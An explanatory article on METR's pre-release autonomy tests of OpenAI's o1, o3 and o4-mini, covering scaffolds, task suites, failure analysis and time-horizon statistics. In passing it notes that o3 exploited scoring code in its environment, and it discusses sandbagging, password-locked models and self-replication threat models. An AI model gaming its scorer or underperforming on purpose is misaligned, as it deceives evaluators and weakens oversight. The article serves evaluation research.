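# METR's pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini

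## METR, OpenAI's reasoning models and how the tests worked

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do with little or no human help. It tested OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024 and two successors, o3 and o4-mini, in spring 2025, in each case before OpenAI released the model to the public. OpenAI summarized the results in each model's system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests, and METR published its own accounts. METR found no sign that any of the three models could cause a catastrophe by acting alone, but said its tests could not establish how capable the models might be with more work.

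### What METR tests for, and who pays

METR is concerned about AI systems that could carry out a harmful project from beginning to end without people being the bottleneck. Such a system might copy itself to rented computers and keep paying for them, or find a hole in a network and write a worm to exploit it. It might also do AI research by itself and so speed up the arrival of stronger systems. In an example protocol for this kind of testing, METR (2024) thought this might be the greater concern. The system would not need bad intentions, since a thief could steal the model and instruct it to attack someone. The protocol does not cover chatbots that give people good advice on engineering a pandemic, for which METR wanted separate tests, so a reassuring result from METR has no bearing on biological weapons.

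METR is funded by donations, from sources including The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute, and by a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies and no compensation for its evaluations. It accepts access to models and large numbers of free tokens (the units of text by which developers measure usage), which it uses for research and engineering as well as tests. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that the organization is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as one example. Another was its openness to donations from individual employees of AI labs, which its current policy rules out. The dependence on access looks like the harder problem, since outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless its developer agrees.

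### Models that reason before they act

OpenAI trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training makes whatever led to good results more likely. The resulting model writes a long chain of thought, text addressed to itself, before it acts or answers. OpenAI (2024) reported in the o1 system card that this training teaches a model to refine its thinking, try different strategies and recognize its own mistakes.

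Long computer tasks require those habits. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper on which the o3 tests were based, sorts a sample of failed attempts by cause. Of 31 failures by an agent built on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. The most common o1 failure was giving up early or submitting an answer without checking it (16 of 32), though o1 was failing at harder tasks, so the two samples are not quite comparable.

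Starting with o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI's reasoning models could use tools while reasoning. According to OpenAI's April 2025 system card, they can search the web, run Python code or crop an image partway through a chain of thought, then continue reasoning with the result.

METR tested earlier checkpoints (versions saved during training) of the models, not the versions released to the public. OpenAI says in its card for o3 and o4-mini that outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but it mentions only the earlier checkpoints in its summary of METR's work. It is hard to tell from outside how much the difference matters. The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes also tested an early version of o1, and they warned that an updated version might yield different findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

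### One test run from start to finish

One of METR's tasks, munge_data, is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another. The instructions do not give the conversion rules, so the test-taker has to infer them from example files. Skilled humans need about 56 minutes.

Each task consists of written instructions, some starter files and a scoring function. METR's software platform, Vivaria, sets up a secure virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from others) with the processors the task requires. A language model on its own only produces text, so METR connects it to the machine through a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, prompts and a procedure for choosing its next step. The model and scaffold together are called an agent.

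METR's basic scaffold runs the model in a simple loop. The model reasons about the task and writes one command, in Python or the language of the command line. The scaffold executes the command and returns the output or error message, and the model writes the next command. On munge_data, an agent might open the example files, draft a script, run it, see that the dates come out wrong and fix them. The scaffold also trims the history when it grows longer than the model can take in at once.

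According to Kwa and colleagues, o1 seemed to struggle with tools and with feedback from its environment, so METR gave it a more elaborate scaffold called triframe. At each step, the model drafts a plan, then proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it. It rates all six twice, on a scale from -2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the command with the highest average rating.

A run ends when the agent submits its answer or reaches its usage limit. In its 2024 protocol, METR recommended a computing budget worth at least twice what a human would cost for the same task. The limits for the 2025 tests are less clear. In an online discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a reader understood the limit on METR's main task set to be 16 million tokens for the two OpenAI models and 2 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reader asked whether this explained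 part of the difference in scores. A METR employee replied that METR had chosen 2 million as high enough not to constrain the agents, that agents tended to stop improving well before that point, and that the choice was "possibly outdated by now".

Code then scores the result between 0 and 1. Many tasks allow only those two values; for the rest, METR sets a success threshold based on human performance. Automatic scoring makes tests easy to repeat. METR ran each agent about eight times per task because, in its experience, identical agents with identical prompts can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Automatic scoring also limits METR to tasks whose success a program can check. The scoring code runs in the same environment as the agent, which o3 later exploited.

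For the human comparison, METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks in the same environment as the models. It recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for success and for speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, an average that a few very slow people do not distort much.

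These times leave out failed attempts, which makes difficult tasks look shorter than they are, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. But when METR gave contractors a few real problems from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. So what METR calls an "hour-long task" takes an hour for a skilled person new to the project, while someone who knows the project could finish it in minutes.

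### The task suites

METR tested o1 on a suite of 77 autonomy tasks, all multi-step jobs on a virtual machine. In one family of tasks, the agent has to work out the hidden rules of a complex environment by observing it and running experiments. METR had been building this collection since at least the March 2024 protocol, which sorted tasks into levels by how long they take a human, from quick factual research (a few minutes) through replicating a machine learning paper (a working day) to building a botnet (weeks). In notes on that early version, METR listed two weaknesses: it had few difficult tasks, and the tasks were not closely tied to particular threats. The tasks measured something more like the "ability to autonomously do engineering and research at human professional level", which is also a fair description of what the later suites measured.

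By the time of o3, METR had three sets of tasks:

- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) is the main one. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of its tasks, from 46 families, in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They range from one minute of human work to about 30 hours, and munge_data is typical of the middle.
- RE-Bench contains seven open-ended problems in AI research engineering, each meant to occupy an expert for about eight hours. In one, the agent has to make a calculation on a graphics processor run as fast as possible. This set bears most directly on the worry about AI speeding up AI research.
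- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) contains 66 tiny tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to hold a password. METR wrote them so that it could place much older and weaker models on the same scale.

HCAST changed between the March 2025 paper and the o3 tests. The METR employee in the discussion of o3 described the changes as newer tasks, clarifications and bug fixes, with no shift in direction, and said METR had retested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the new version to make the comparison fair. But OpenAI's card warns that the o3 figures are not directly comparable with METR's earlier work, including the o1 result. The choice of tasks affects the results. When METR revised its suite and testing software again in January 2026, its estimate of the task length at which Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, according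 to the forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*.

### Why a score is a lower bound

If an agent completes a task honestly, it can do that task, but failure can have causes other than a lack of ability. Evaluators therefore treat a score as a lower bound on the model's ability. A safety argument usually needs an upper bound, a level the model can be trusted not to exceed, which is much harder to get.

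The gap between the two depends on elicitation, which is the work on prompts, scaffolds or further training that brings out a model's best performance. In a set of guidelines, METR (2024) sorted failures by how easily such work would remove them. "Spurious" failures include the scaffold cutting off the instructions by mistake, the model refusing on ethical grounds, and the model submitting an unchecked answer with most of its budget unspent. A little extra training or a bug fix would fix these on almost any task. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept, have no obvious fix. METR also recognized "tradeoffs". For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but teaching it to hurry would hurt its performance on other tasks.

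If an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks and half of its 60 failures are spurious, for example, a modest amount of work might raise its score to 70. Someone who stole the model could do that work, and so, in effect, could the many users who try out prompts and tools after a release.

Turning the score into an upper bound would therefore take much more than running the tests. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should first improve the agent on a separate set of practice tasks. On the real test, they should fix each spurious failure and rerun the task, or count it as a success. They should also read the transcript of every run that didn't get full marks and record why. They should then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the performance dramatically, and ideally a second team should try to prove them wrong. METR also suggested testing this procedure on a "password-locked" model, which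 is trained to hide its abilities unless the prompt contains a password, to see whether the evaluators would be fooled.

If a safety argument needs 95% confidence that a model is below some threshold, and the confidence interval still includes that threshold, the 2024 protocol requires either rerunning all the tasks until the interval excludes it, with a correction for stopping early, or treating the model as above the threshold.

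METR acknowledged that this was partly guesswork. When it published the guidelines, it had not yet used them for a full evaluation or confirmed by experiment that failures divide up in this way. It also had no mapping from scores to danger that it felt able to defend. It said only that a model scoring below one hour on the protocol's task-length scale seemed unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, which it called a very conservative bound.

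Careful elicitation may not help against sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. To rule out sandbagging, an evaluator probably needs to see the model's reasoning and know something about its training, and the developer controls access to both. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that for GPT-5, in August 2025, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning and got OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist".

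In the o1 system card, OpenAI similarly called its own safety tests a lower bound on potential risks, since more fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out behavior that neither it nor its outside testers had seen.

Even a lower bound on an agent's abilities can be too high, because an agent may pass a task only because it has memorized the solution, guessed luckily or cheated. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear goals, few irreversible mistakes and no other people to deal with. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each additional kind a task had. So even a genuine success on HCAST is limited evidence of what an agent could do in a real company's network.

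### From o1-preview to o3

The dates below come mostly from METR's list of its evaluations and from METR's newsletter.

- **September 12, 2024:** OpenAI releases o1-preview and o1-mini. METR finds that they do not exceed the best public model it has tested, but cannot confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities.
- **December 5, 2024:** OpenAI publishes the o1 system card, with a summary of METR's tests on an earlier checkpoint.
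- **January 31, 2025:** METR publishes its own report on o1, together with results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- **February 27, 2025:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.5. METR had received an earlier checkpoint a week before.
- **March 17 and 19, 2025:** METR presents HCAST and then, two days later, its method of measuring AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete.
- **April 4, 2025:** METR publishes its results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
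- **April 16, 2025:** OpenAI releases o3 and o4-mini, and METR publishes its preliminary evaluation of both on the same day.

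## How much the agent's design changed the o1 result

METR tested o1 with two scaffolds. With the basic one, the o1 agent seemed to do worse than an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model in the comparison. With the other, which OpenAI described as slightly adapted to o1, it beat Claude and performed about as well as humans who had two hours for each attempt. Both results come from OpenAI's summary in the o1 system card, published on December 5, 2024, eight weeks before METR's own report.

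### Six candidate commands instead of one

The basic scaffold runs whatever command the model writes. In the adapted scaffold, the model chose from six options at each step, as it does in triframe, the scaffold Kwa and colleagues later used for o1. In triframe, the same model acts in turn as advisor, actor and rater, and the scaffold runs the proposal the rater scores highest.

Suppose o1 has rewritten a script and is about to submit it without running it. In the basic loop, that decision ends the attempt. In triframe, submission is only one of six proposals, and a proposal to run the script first may get a higher score. The same selection can weed out commands that call a tool incorrectly. For example, if a model wrote an unusable command one time in five and its six proposals were independent, all six would be unusable about once in 16,000 steps (0.2 to the sixth power). Proposals from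 one model tend to share mistakes, so the real benefit would be much smaller, and it also depends on the rater scoring the good command highest. Triframe should protect better against slips than against misunderstandings of the problem, which would probably affect all six proposals.

For every command that triframe runs, the model has to write a plan, six commands and twelve ratings, which takes extra computation. Some of o1's improvement may therefore come from that computation rather than from a better fit between scaffold and model. OpenAI did not report how much each change contributed. A larger token allowance on the basic scaffold probably would not have produced the same improvement, though. Kwa and colleagues found that most models' success rates leveled off far below their token limits.

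Kwa and colleagues estimate that adapting the agent to o1 took two to three engineer-weeks, though some of that work may have come after the system card. METR spent about as much effort on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and made only minor changes for every other model. It developed its scaffolds on separate practice tasks, which makes it less likely that the improvement came only from fitting them to the test tasks.

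The comparison with Claude is uneven because OpenAI's chart shows o1 on its adapted scaffold and Claude on the basic one. On the scaffold that both models used, Claude did better. It is unknown how Claude would have done with six options to choose from. There is a case for METR's approach, since a test of what each model can do should give each the scaffold that suits it, and the basic one may already have suited Claude. But concluding that o1 was the more capable agent requires assuming that METR searched equally hard for a scaffold that suited Claude.

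o1 matched people with a two-hour limit in average score across the whole suite. People with that limit fail the tasks that take longer and some of the shorter ones, so the match does not mean that o1 could reliably do two-hour jobs. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the task length at which METR's own skilled human testers succeeded half the time was only about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. They considered this estimate artificially low, since the payment scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up and moving on. Using the same kind of calculation on a different set of tasks, they got about 39 minutes for o1.

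### Scaffold effects in other models

METR had similar trouble with other models in the following months. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) described the Chinese company DeepSeek's model as capable at programming but "very sensitive to the scaffolding we used". A month later, METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reported that R1, another DeepSeek model, occasionally called functions incorrectly or made up their results.

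Controlled measurements are available only for newer models. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models through three scaffolds on the same questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The first scaffold was a simple loop much like METR's basic one, the second had a planner, an actor and a rater and was loosely modeled on triframe, and the third wrote a complete plan before using any tools. Starace registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterward.

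The largest difference between a model's best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault. When Starace counted those attempts as failures, the difference was 14 points. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on the same questions and with every attempt counted, it was 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions.

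The 28-point difference can't be assumed to hold for o1. The simple loop in Starace's experiment had somewhat different tools from the other two scaffolds, so the tools may account for part of the difference. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, and reasoning is what distinguishes o1. The finding that a good scaffold for one model can be a mediocre one for another does carry over. The planner-actor-rater design beat the simple loop on the harder questions for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's.

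Starace also cites Ndzomga's (2026) study of 33 scaffolds, in which agents' absolute scores changed but their ranking stayed fairly stable. Although o1 and Claude changed places in the ranking, the o1 result does not contradict this study, because only o1's scaffold changed.

### Research engineering and hidden rules

Even with the adapted scaffold, triframe, o1 did worse than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on some tasks. In the later results of Kwa and colleagues, o1 succeeded in 7% of its attempts at the research engineering problems of RE-Bench, while Claude, still on the basic scaffold, succeeded in 11%. On HCAST, the larger set of software tasks, o1 did better, with 54% to Claude's 46%.

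The RE-Bench difference is small, roughly four successes against six across seven problems with about eight runs at each. An attempt counted as a success only if it matched the average score of people who had worked on the problem for about eight hours, so even a good partial solution could count as a failure.

Ranking a model by percentile among human experts gives it credit for partial solutions. METR put DeepSeek-R1 at about the 28th percentile when it had 16 hours per problem, and described this as much lower than either o1 or the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So o1 was some way above the weakest quarter of the experts, though it seldom matched their average. It did decently on hard problems but was far from able to replace a research engineer.

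The most striking result came from env_scientist, a family of tasks about working out an environment's hidden rules. According to OpenAI, o1 succeeded on one of these tasks that METR had never seen a public model complete. Tasks like this are difficult for AI agents. Kwa and colleagues later found that two other kinds of task, in which the agent has to guess a hidden function and is penalized for each probe, were among the hardest for their length.

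OpenAI did not say how many attempts o1 needed. One success would show that o1 has the ability, provided that it was not a fluke, and a fluke seems less likely here than on a multiple-choice question. The result is also odd given the rest of o1's record, since o1 could discover the rules of an unfamiliar world but had trouble using the tools it was given. This is a reason to suspect that it would have passed other tasks too with better tools.

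### Failures that METR considered spurious

After adapting the scaffold, which fixed some of the agent's problems, METR reviewed o1's remaining failures. It estimated that about 70% were "likely-spurious", meaning that they probably did not reflect the limits of the model's ability. Incorrect tool use was one example.

An invented example shows how much could depend on these failures. An agent fails 60% of its attempts, and 70% of those failures are spurious, so spurious failures make up 42% of all attempts. If further work turns a third of the spurious failures into successes, the success rate rises by 0.60 × 0.70 × 1/3 = 0.14, from 40% to 54%. Fixing half of them would raise the rate to 61%, and fixing all of them would raise it to 82%.

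Fourteen points would be a large change on METR's tests. In the HCAST results of Kwa and colleagues, o1 scored only 10 points higher than o1-preview, so a few weeks of work on an agent might matter as much as a new model.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that removing even some of the failures METR classed as spurious would lead to a big leap in performance. He added that the problem would be very easy to fix if o1 was failing because METR did not know the right format for its tool calls. A METR staff member replied that METR's criteria for "spurious" were rather broad and covered many problems that small changes to a scaffold would not easily fix. In METR's experiments with earlier models, about half of the problems it classed as spurious could be fixed with a small amount of effort.

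This meaning is looser than the one in METR's 2024 guidelines, where a failure is spurious if a little training or a bug fix would remove it. Here, the 70% covers failures that do not seem to come from the core of the task, and roughly half of them might be easy to repair. A repaired attempt could still fail, because an agent that calls a tool correctly may then misread the output. If half of the spurious failures were repairable and two thirds of the repaired attempts then succeeded, one third of the spurious failures would become successes, as in the example above.

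The 32 failed o1 runs that Kwa and colleagues later sorted by cause provide a rough check on the 70%. In 16 of them, o1 gave up early or did not check its work. Seven failed through errors of reasoning, six through poor planning or tool choice, and two through repeating a failed action, and the researchers could not place the last one. If only the first 16 and the two repetitive runs count as spurious, the share is 56%. Including poor planning and tool choice raises it to 75%. METR's estimate falls within this range, but the range is wide and depends almost entirely on whether giving up counts as a spurious failure.

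### Why METR would not call the result an upper bound

OpenAI reported that METR did not consider o1's score a good upper bound on what further scaffolding, fine-tuning or other training could achieve, and listed four reasons, including the spurious failures and the model's qualitatively impressive reasoning, along with its success on env_scientist. Another was that METR lacked information about how OpenAI had trained the model, including the tool formats it had learned.

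The remaining reason was how much the first round of tailoring had helped. This may be the strongest reason, because it does not depend on anyone's judgment about what counts as spurious. Evaluators have some evidence that an agent is near its ceiling when, after weeks of work, their latest changes make no difference, but METR's changes had made a large one. Its staff member said that o1-preview had also improved substantially after only a few days of human effort, and that outside scaffolds such as AIDE had raised its coding performance further after the release. The staff member expected comparable gains for o1, but noted that better scaffolding had not yet brought anything groundbreaking.

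One could reply that a failure nobody has fixed may still show a real weakness. METR was testing autonomy, and handling tools, noticing errors and finishing a job are a large part of autonomy. An AI system that has to copy itself to a rented server, unassisted, will fail if it can't issue the commands, however well it reasons. It would also be odd to excuse every failure that a better scaffold might prevent, because a sufficiently elaborate scaffold would do much of the task itself.

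Some of METR's own observations support this reply. In one cybersecurity task, the agent had to open a file in an unknown encoding. Kwa and colleagues never saw an agent run the standard command that identifies a file's type, and even the best models tried one encoding after another. Kwa and colleagues saw the same habit elsewhere, with agents guessing how an interface worked and opening the documentation only after an error. The encoding failure looks spurious because a one-line hint would fix it, but a model that looks for information only after it has failed has a general weakness, and no hint covers every case.

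METR also gave o1 six real problems from its own code and had the code's maintainers grade the results. o1 averaged at least 0.85 out of 1 on two of them and scored zero on every attempt at the other four. One of those four only required writing simple comments in ten files and had taken a maintainer five minutes. The models seemed to know the tools and techniques but to struggle with the wider context of a real codebase. This seems to be a limit of o1's ability at the time rather than a formatting problem.

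The reply is a good argument against adding the whole 70% to o1's score. It is a weaker argument for treating the measured score as a ceiling, because OpenAI, someone who stole the model, or users with months to experiment could still fix some of the failures. Whether a failure counts as a weakness depends on who is expected to use the model and for how long.

METR's staff member concluded that, because no one can try every prompt and scaffold, an argument that a model can't do something depends on the evaluators having tried at least as hard as later users will. That is almost never true before a release. To make up for it, the evaluators would need some advantage, such as a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, or permission to do a small amount of fine-tuning. The staff member said that evaluators rarely get a substantial advantage of this kind, for practical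 and economic reasons.

### The US and UK institutes' tests

The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) tested an early version of o1 at about the same time and, like METR, found that it had problems calling tools and formatting its output. They adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but kept a plain loop with one command per step, which was closer to METR's basic scaffold than to its adapted one.

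The US institute used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, in which an agent has to improve the quality or speed of a machine learning model. It scaled the scores so that 0% was the starting point and 100% was the best human result. The UK institute used its own software, machine learning and general reasoning tasks. The table compares o1 with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
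|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench (US), average attempt | 48% | 49% |
| MLAgentBench (US), best of ten attempts | 81% | 73% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 50% | 67% |
| Machine learning (UK) | 2% | 2% |
| Inferring a hidden rule (UK) | 84% | 51% |
| Working with faulty tools (UK) | 24% | 72% |

o1 was clearly behind Claude on software engineering, much as it had been on METR's basic scaffold. The two were level on machine learning, and both scored close to zero on the UK institute's longer tasks, which take a human expert an hour or more.

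The last two rows show the same uneven strengths that METR described. In the hidden-rule tasks, which are much like a smaller env_scientist, the agent has to work out what a function is testing for, and o1 did far better than Claude. In the faulty-tools tasks, the agent has to notice when a tool has given a wrong answer and correct for it. o1 did far worse on these than both Claude and its predecessor, o1-preview, which scored 73%. The drop from o1-preview is hard to explain by a general weakness in OpenAI's models, and may be a quirk of the early version of o1 that the institutes received.

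o1 did much better when it was allowed several attempts. Its best of ten attempts at each MLAgentBench task was better on average than Claude's, though the difference was within the margin of error. On the UK institute's shorter tasks, o1 succeeded in 55% of single attempts and Claude in 58%. When one success in several attempts was enough, o1 reached 84% and Claude 81%. o1 would therefore have been about as useful as Claude to someone who could check the results and run the agent again, but anyone who needed the job done the first time would often have preferred Claude.

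These tests are only partly independent of METR's. The UK institute adapted just over half of its task families from METR's tasks, including the hidden-rule tasks, and most of the estimates of how long the tasks take humans came from METR. A flaw in METR's tasks could have affected both sets of results. However, the faulty-tools tasks came from OpenAI, MLAgentBench came from academic researchers, and each institute built and ran its own agents.

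The institutes were as cautious as METR in interpreting their scores. They noted that their error bars did not include the effect of changing the agent's design. They had spent much less on each task than a human would have cost, and they expected users to discover techniques they had missed. They also thought a version of o1 better optimized for tool use might do better on many of the tests.

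## The time horizons of o3 and o4-mini

When METR tested o3 and o4-mini in spring 2025, it estimated each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR had previously compared a model's average score with that of people working to a time limit. OpenAI reported horizons of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini.

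The 90 minutes in o3's horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long o3 can work unattended. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR keeps its current estimates, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also applies only to tasks like METR's, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

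### How METR computes a horizon

The calculation starts with a length for every task. For most tasks, this is the average time taken by the people who succeeded. For 21 tasks in the original suite, Kwa and colleagues had no usable human times, so they relied on researchers' estimates. They counted every RE-Bench problem as eight hours, the time limit they had given people.

METR then runs the agent about eight times on each task, records the share of successes, and fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly zero for very long ones. It uses the logarithm of task length, so the step from 10 minutes to 20 counts the same as the step from two hours to four. The formula can be written as

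p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t is the task's length for humans, h is the model's horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of β, which is why h is the 50% horizon. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds.

For each model, METR's software finds the h and β that make the model's record of successes and failures most likely. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so 16 variants of one puzzle count as four tasks.

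The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The task length at which the model succeeds with probability p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

To get a 95% interval, METR randomly selects task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. The interval estimates how much the horizon might have differed if METR had happened to write other tasks of the same general kind.

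A model can have a 50% success rate because it has an even chance on every task, or because it always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the other half. METR's results fall between these two cases. For example, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

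### The published figures

METR published more exact figures in June 2025, in a data file accompanying its tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models. The file lists the same task version for every model. The horizons below are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 (46–169) | 20 (7–46) | 65% |
| o4-mini | 78 (35–152) | 15 (5–37) | 64% |
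| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 (28–89) | 15 (6–31) | 60% |
| o1 with adapted scaffold | 39 (18–82) | 6 (2–17) | 56% |

o3's average score was only about 5 percentage points higher than Claude's, yet its horizon was 70% longer. Much of the suite does not help to separate these models, because all of them pass nearly every task that takes a person a few seconds and fail most of the longest ones. The differences come from the tasks in the middle. There, o3's success rate drops by only about 15 points each time the length doubles, so a modest number of extra successes translates into a much longer horizon.

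shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, counted only 14 METR tasks with lengths between one and four hours, the range that contains the horizons of both o3 and o4-mini. If METR had estimated o3's horizon from those 14 tasks alone, and o3 had always passed one task that it always failed, its success rate would have been 7 points higher and its horizon roughly a third longer. METR also fits its curve to shorter and longer tasks, so a single task matters less, but the estimate then depends on the curve having the right shape.

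### What the overlapping intervals allow

The intervals for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet overlap between 46 and 89 minutes. METR may still have been able to tell the two models apart, because most of the uncertainty is about the tasks, and both models attempted the same ones.

Tasks that take people the same amount of time vary widely in difficulty for AI, as Kwa and colleagues explain. If METR happened to pick tasks that are easy for AI, it would overestimate every model's time horizon. That error would shift the estimates for o3 and Claude in the same direction and have much less effect on the ratio between them.

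By a rough calculation, the published intervals correspond to standard errors on a logarithmic scale of about 0.33 for o3 and 0.30 for Claude. If the two errors were independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of o3's horizon to Claude's would run from 0.7 to 4.1, so the two horizons might well be equal. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the interval would run from 1.1 to 2.5. Any correlation above about 0.63 would rule out equality at the 95% level.

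The 0.8 is an assumption, but the correlation is probably high. Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between them, though this is a related but different quantity. With a correlation of 0.8, o3's horizon would be between 1.5 and 3.7 times o1's, and between 0.8 and 1.9 times o4-mini's. So o3 was very probably ahead of o1 and probably ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the data do not show whether o3 or o4-mini was ahead.

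A better test would draw one random selection of tasks, fit both models' curves to it, compute the ratio and repeat. METR's published intervals do not allow this because its software resamples the tasks independently for each model. Even this test would account only for chance in the choice of tasks and runs, not for differences in how METR ran the models.

### o3's chances on an eight-hour task

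The two horizons in METR's data are enough to recover the slope of o3's curve. The 50% horizon is 92.2 minutes and the 80% horizon is 20.4, a ratio of 4.52. Rearranging the formula for the 80% horizon gives

β = ln 4 / ln 4.52 = 1.386 / 1.509 = 0.92

For an eight-hour task, t is 480 minutes. The odds of success are (92.2/480)^0.92, or about 0.22, which makes the probability 0.22/1.22, or 18%.

An 18% chance of success is substantial for an eight-hour task, which is more than five times as long as o3's horizon. It might be enough for an attacker who could run the agent repeatedly and check the results. However, given the pattern METR found for GPT-5, o3 could probably do a few eight-hour tasks fairly often and most of them never, so repeated runs would not help much with most tasks.

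The estimate is also shaky because the original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, half of them RE-Bench problems, and because the slopes are uncertain. The same arithmetic gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 9% chance of completing an eight-hour task and o1 a 14% chance, even though Claude had the longer horizon. If both had o3's slope, Claude would have a 12% chance and o1 a 9% chance, which is more believable. In a March 2026 research note, METR (2026) found that using one slope for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than fitting a separate slope to each.

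METR also disclosed in the note that, until March 3, 2026, a mistake in its software had penalized steep slopes and made every curve a little too shallow. This overstates success on long tasks and understates the 80% horizon, so the 18% is probably slightly too high and the 20 minutes slightly too low.

The formula implies that o3 would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 37 seconds or less. METR does not report 99% horizons. It would need many more short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Models also sometimes fail trivial tasks, which a logistic curve does not handle well. The lack of a measured 99% horizon matters for safety because a hundred-step plan in which every step must work needs an agent that is very reliable on short tasks.

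### From "two hours" to 39 minutes

In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 on its adapted scaffold performed about as well as people given two hours per attempt. In the 2025 data, o1 on an adapted scaffold has a time horizon of 39 minutes. The figures differ because they measure different things, not because o1 had become worse.

The 2024 comparison estimated how long people would need to match o1's average score across the whole suite. It included people's failures, both on short tasks and on tasks too long to finish in two hours. The time horizon uses only people's successful attempts, and only to measure how long tasks take.

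To see how both descriptions can be true, suppose a suite has equal numbers of tasks at four lengths. The figures below for o1 come from its 2025 curve, and those for people with a two-hour limit are invented.

| Task length | o1 | People with two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 42% | 60% |
| 4 hours | 21% | 0% |
| 16 hours | 9% | 0% |
| Average | 35% | 35% |

The people do better than o1 on tasks they have time to finish. o1 catches up by occasionally succeeding on tasks they can't finish. On tasks that take people exactly two hours, o1's curve implies a success rate of only 30%.

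The 2024 figure also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If the suite had twice as many 16-hour tasks, o1's average would be about 30% and the people's 28%, so people would need more than two hours to match o1, even though neither's abilities had changed. In principle, the horizon is less sensitive to the mix, because the curve takes the length of each task into account.

Other changes prevent an exact conversion between the two figures. METR used 77 tasks for the 2024 comparison and 170 in the original time-horizon suite, and it now turns partial scores into a pass or a fail. But the direction of the difference is unsurprising, since even METR's human testers had a horizon of only about an hour and a half by the same method.

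On the same measure, o3's time horizon was more than twice as long as o1's. The figures of "two hours" for o1 and "1 hour 30 minutes" for o3 come from different measures, so comparing them could mislead a reader into thinking o3 was less capable.

### Task versions, tokens and scaffolds

METR ran o3 and o4-mini on two versions of its tasks in April 2025. According to a METR employee, the main bar chart of time horizons used the updated HCAST tasks for every model, while a second chart, placing o3 and o4-mini on METR's long-run trend, used the original ones. Differences between task versions therefore don't affect comparisons within either chart, and OpenAI's warning about comparisons with METR's earlier work applies to the updated tasks.

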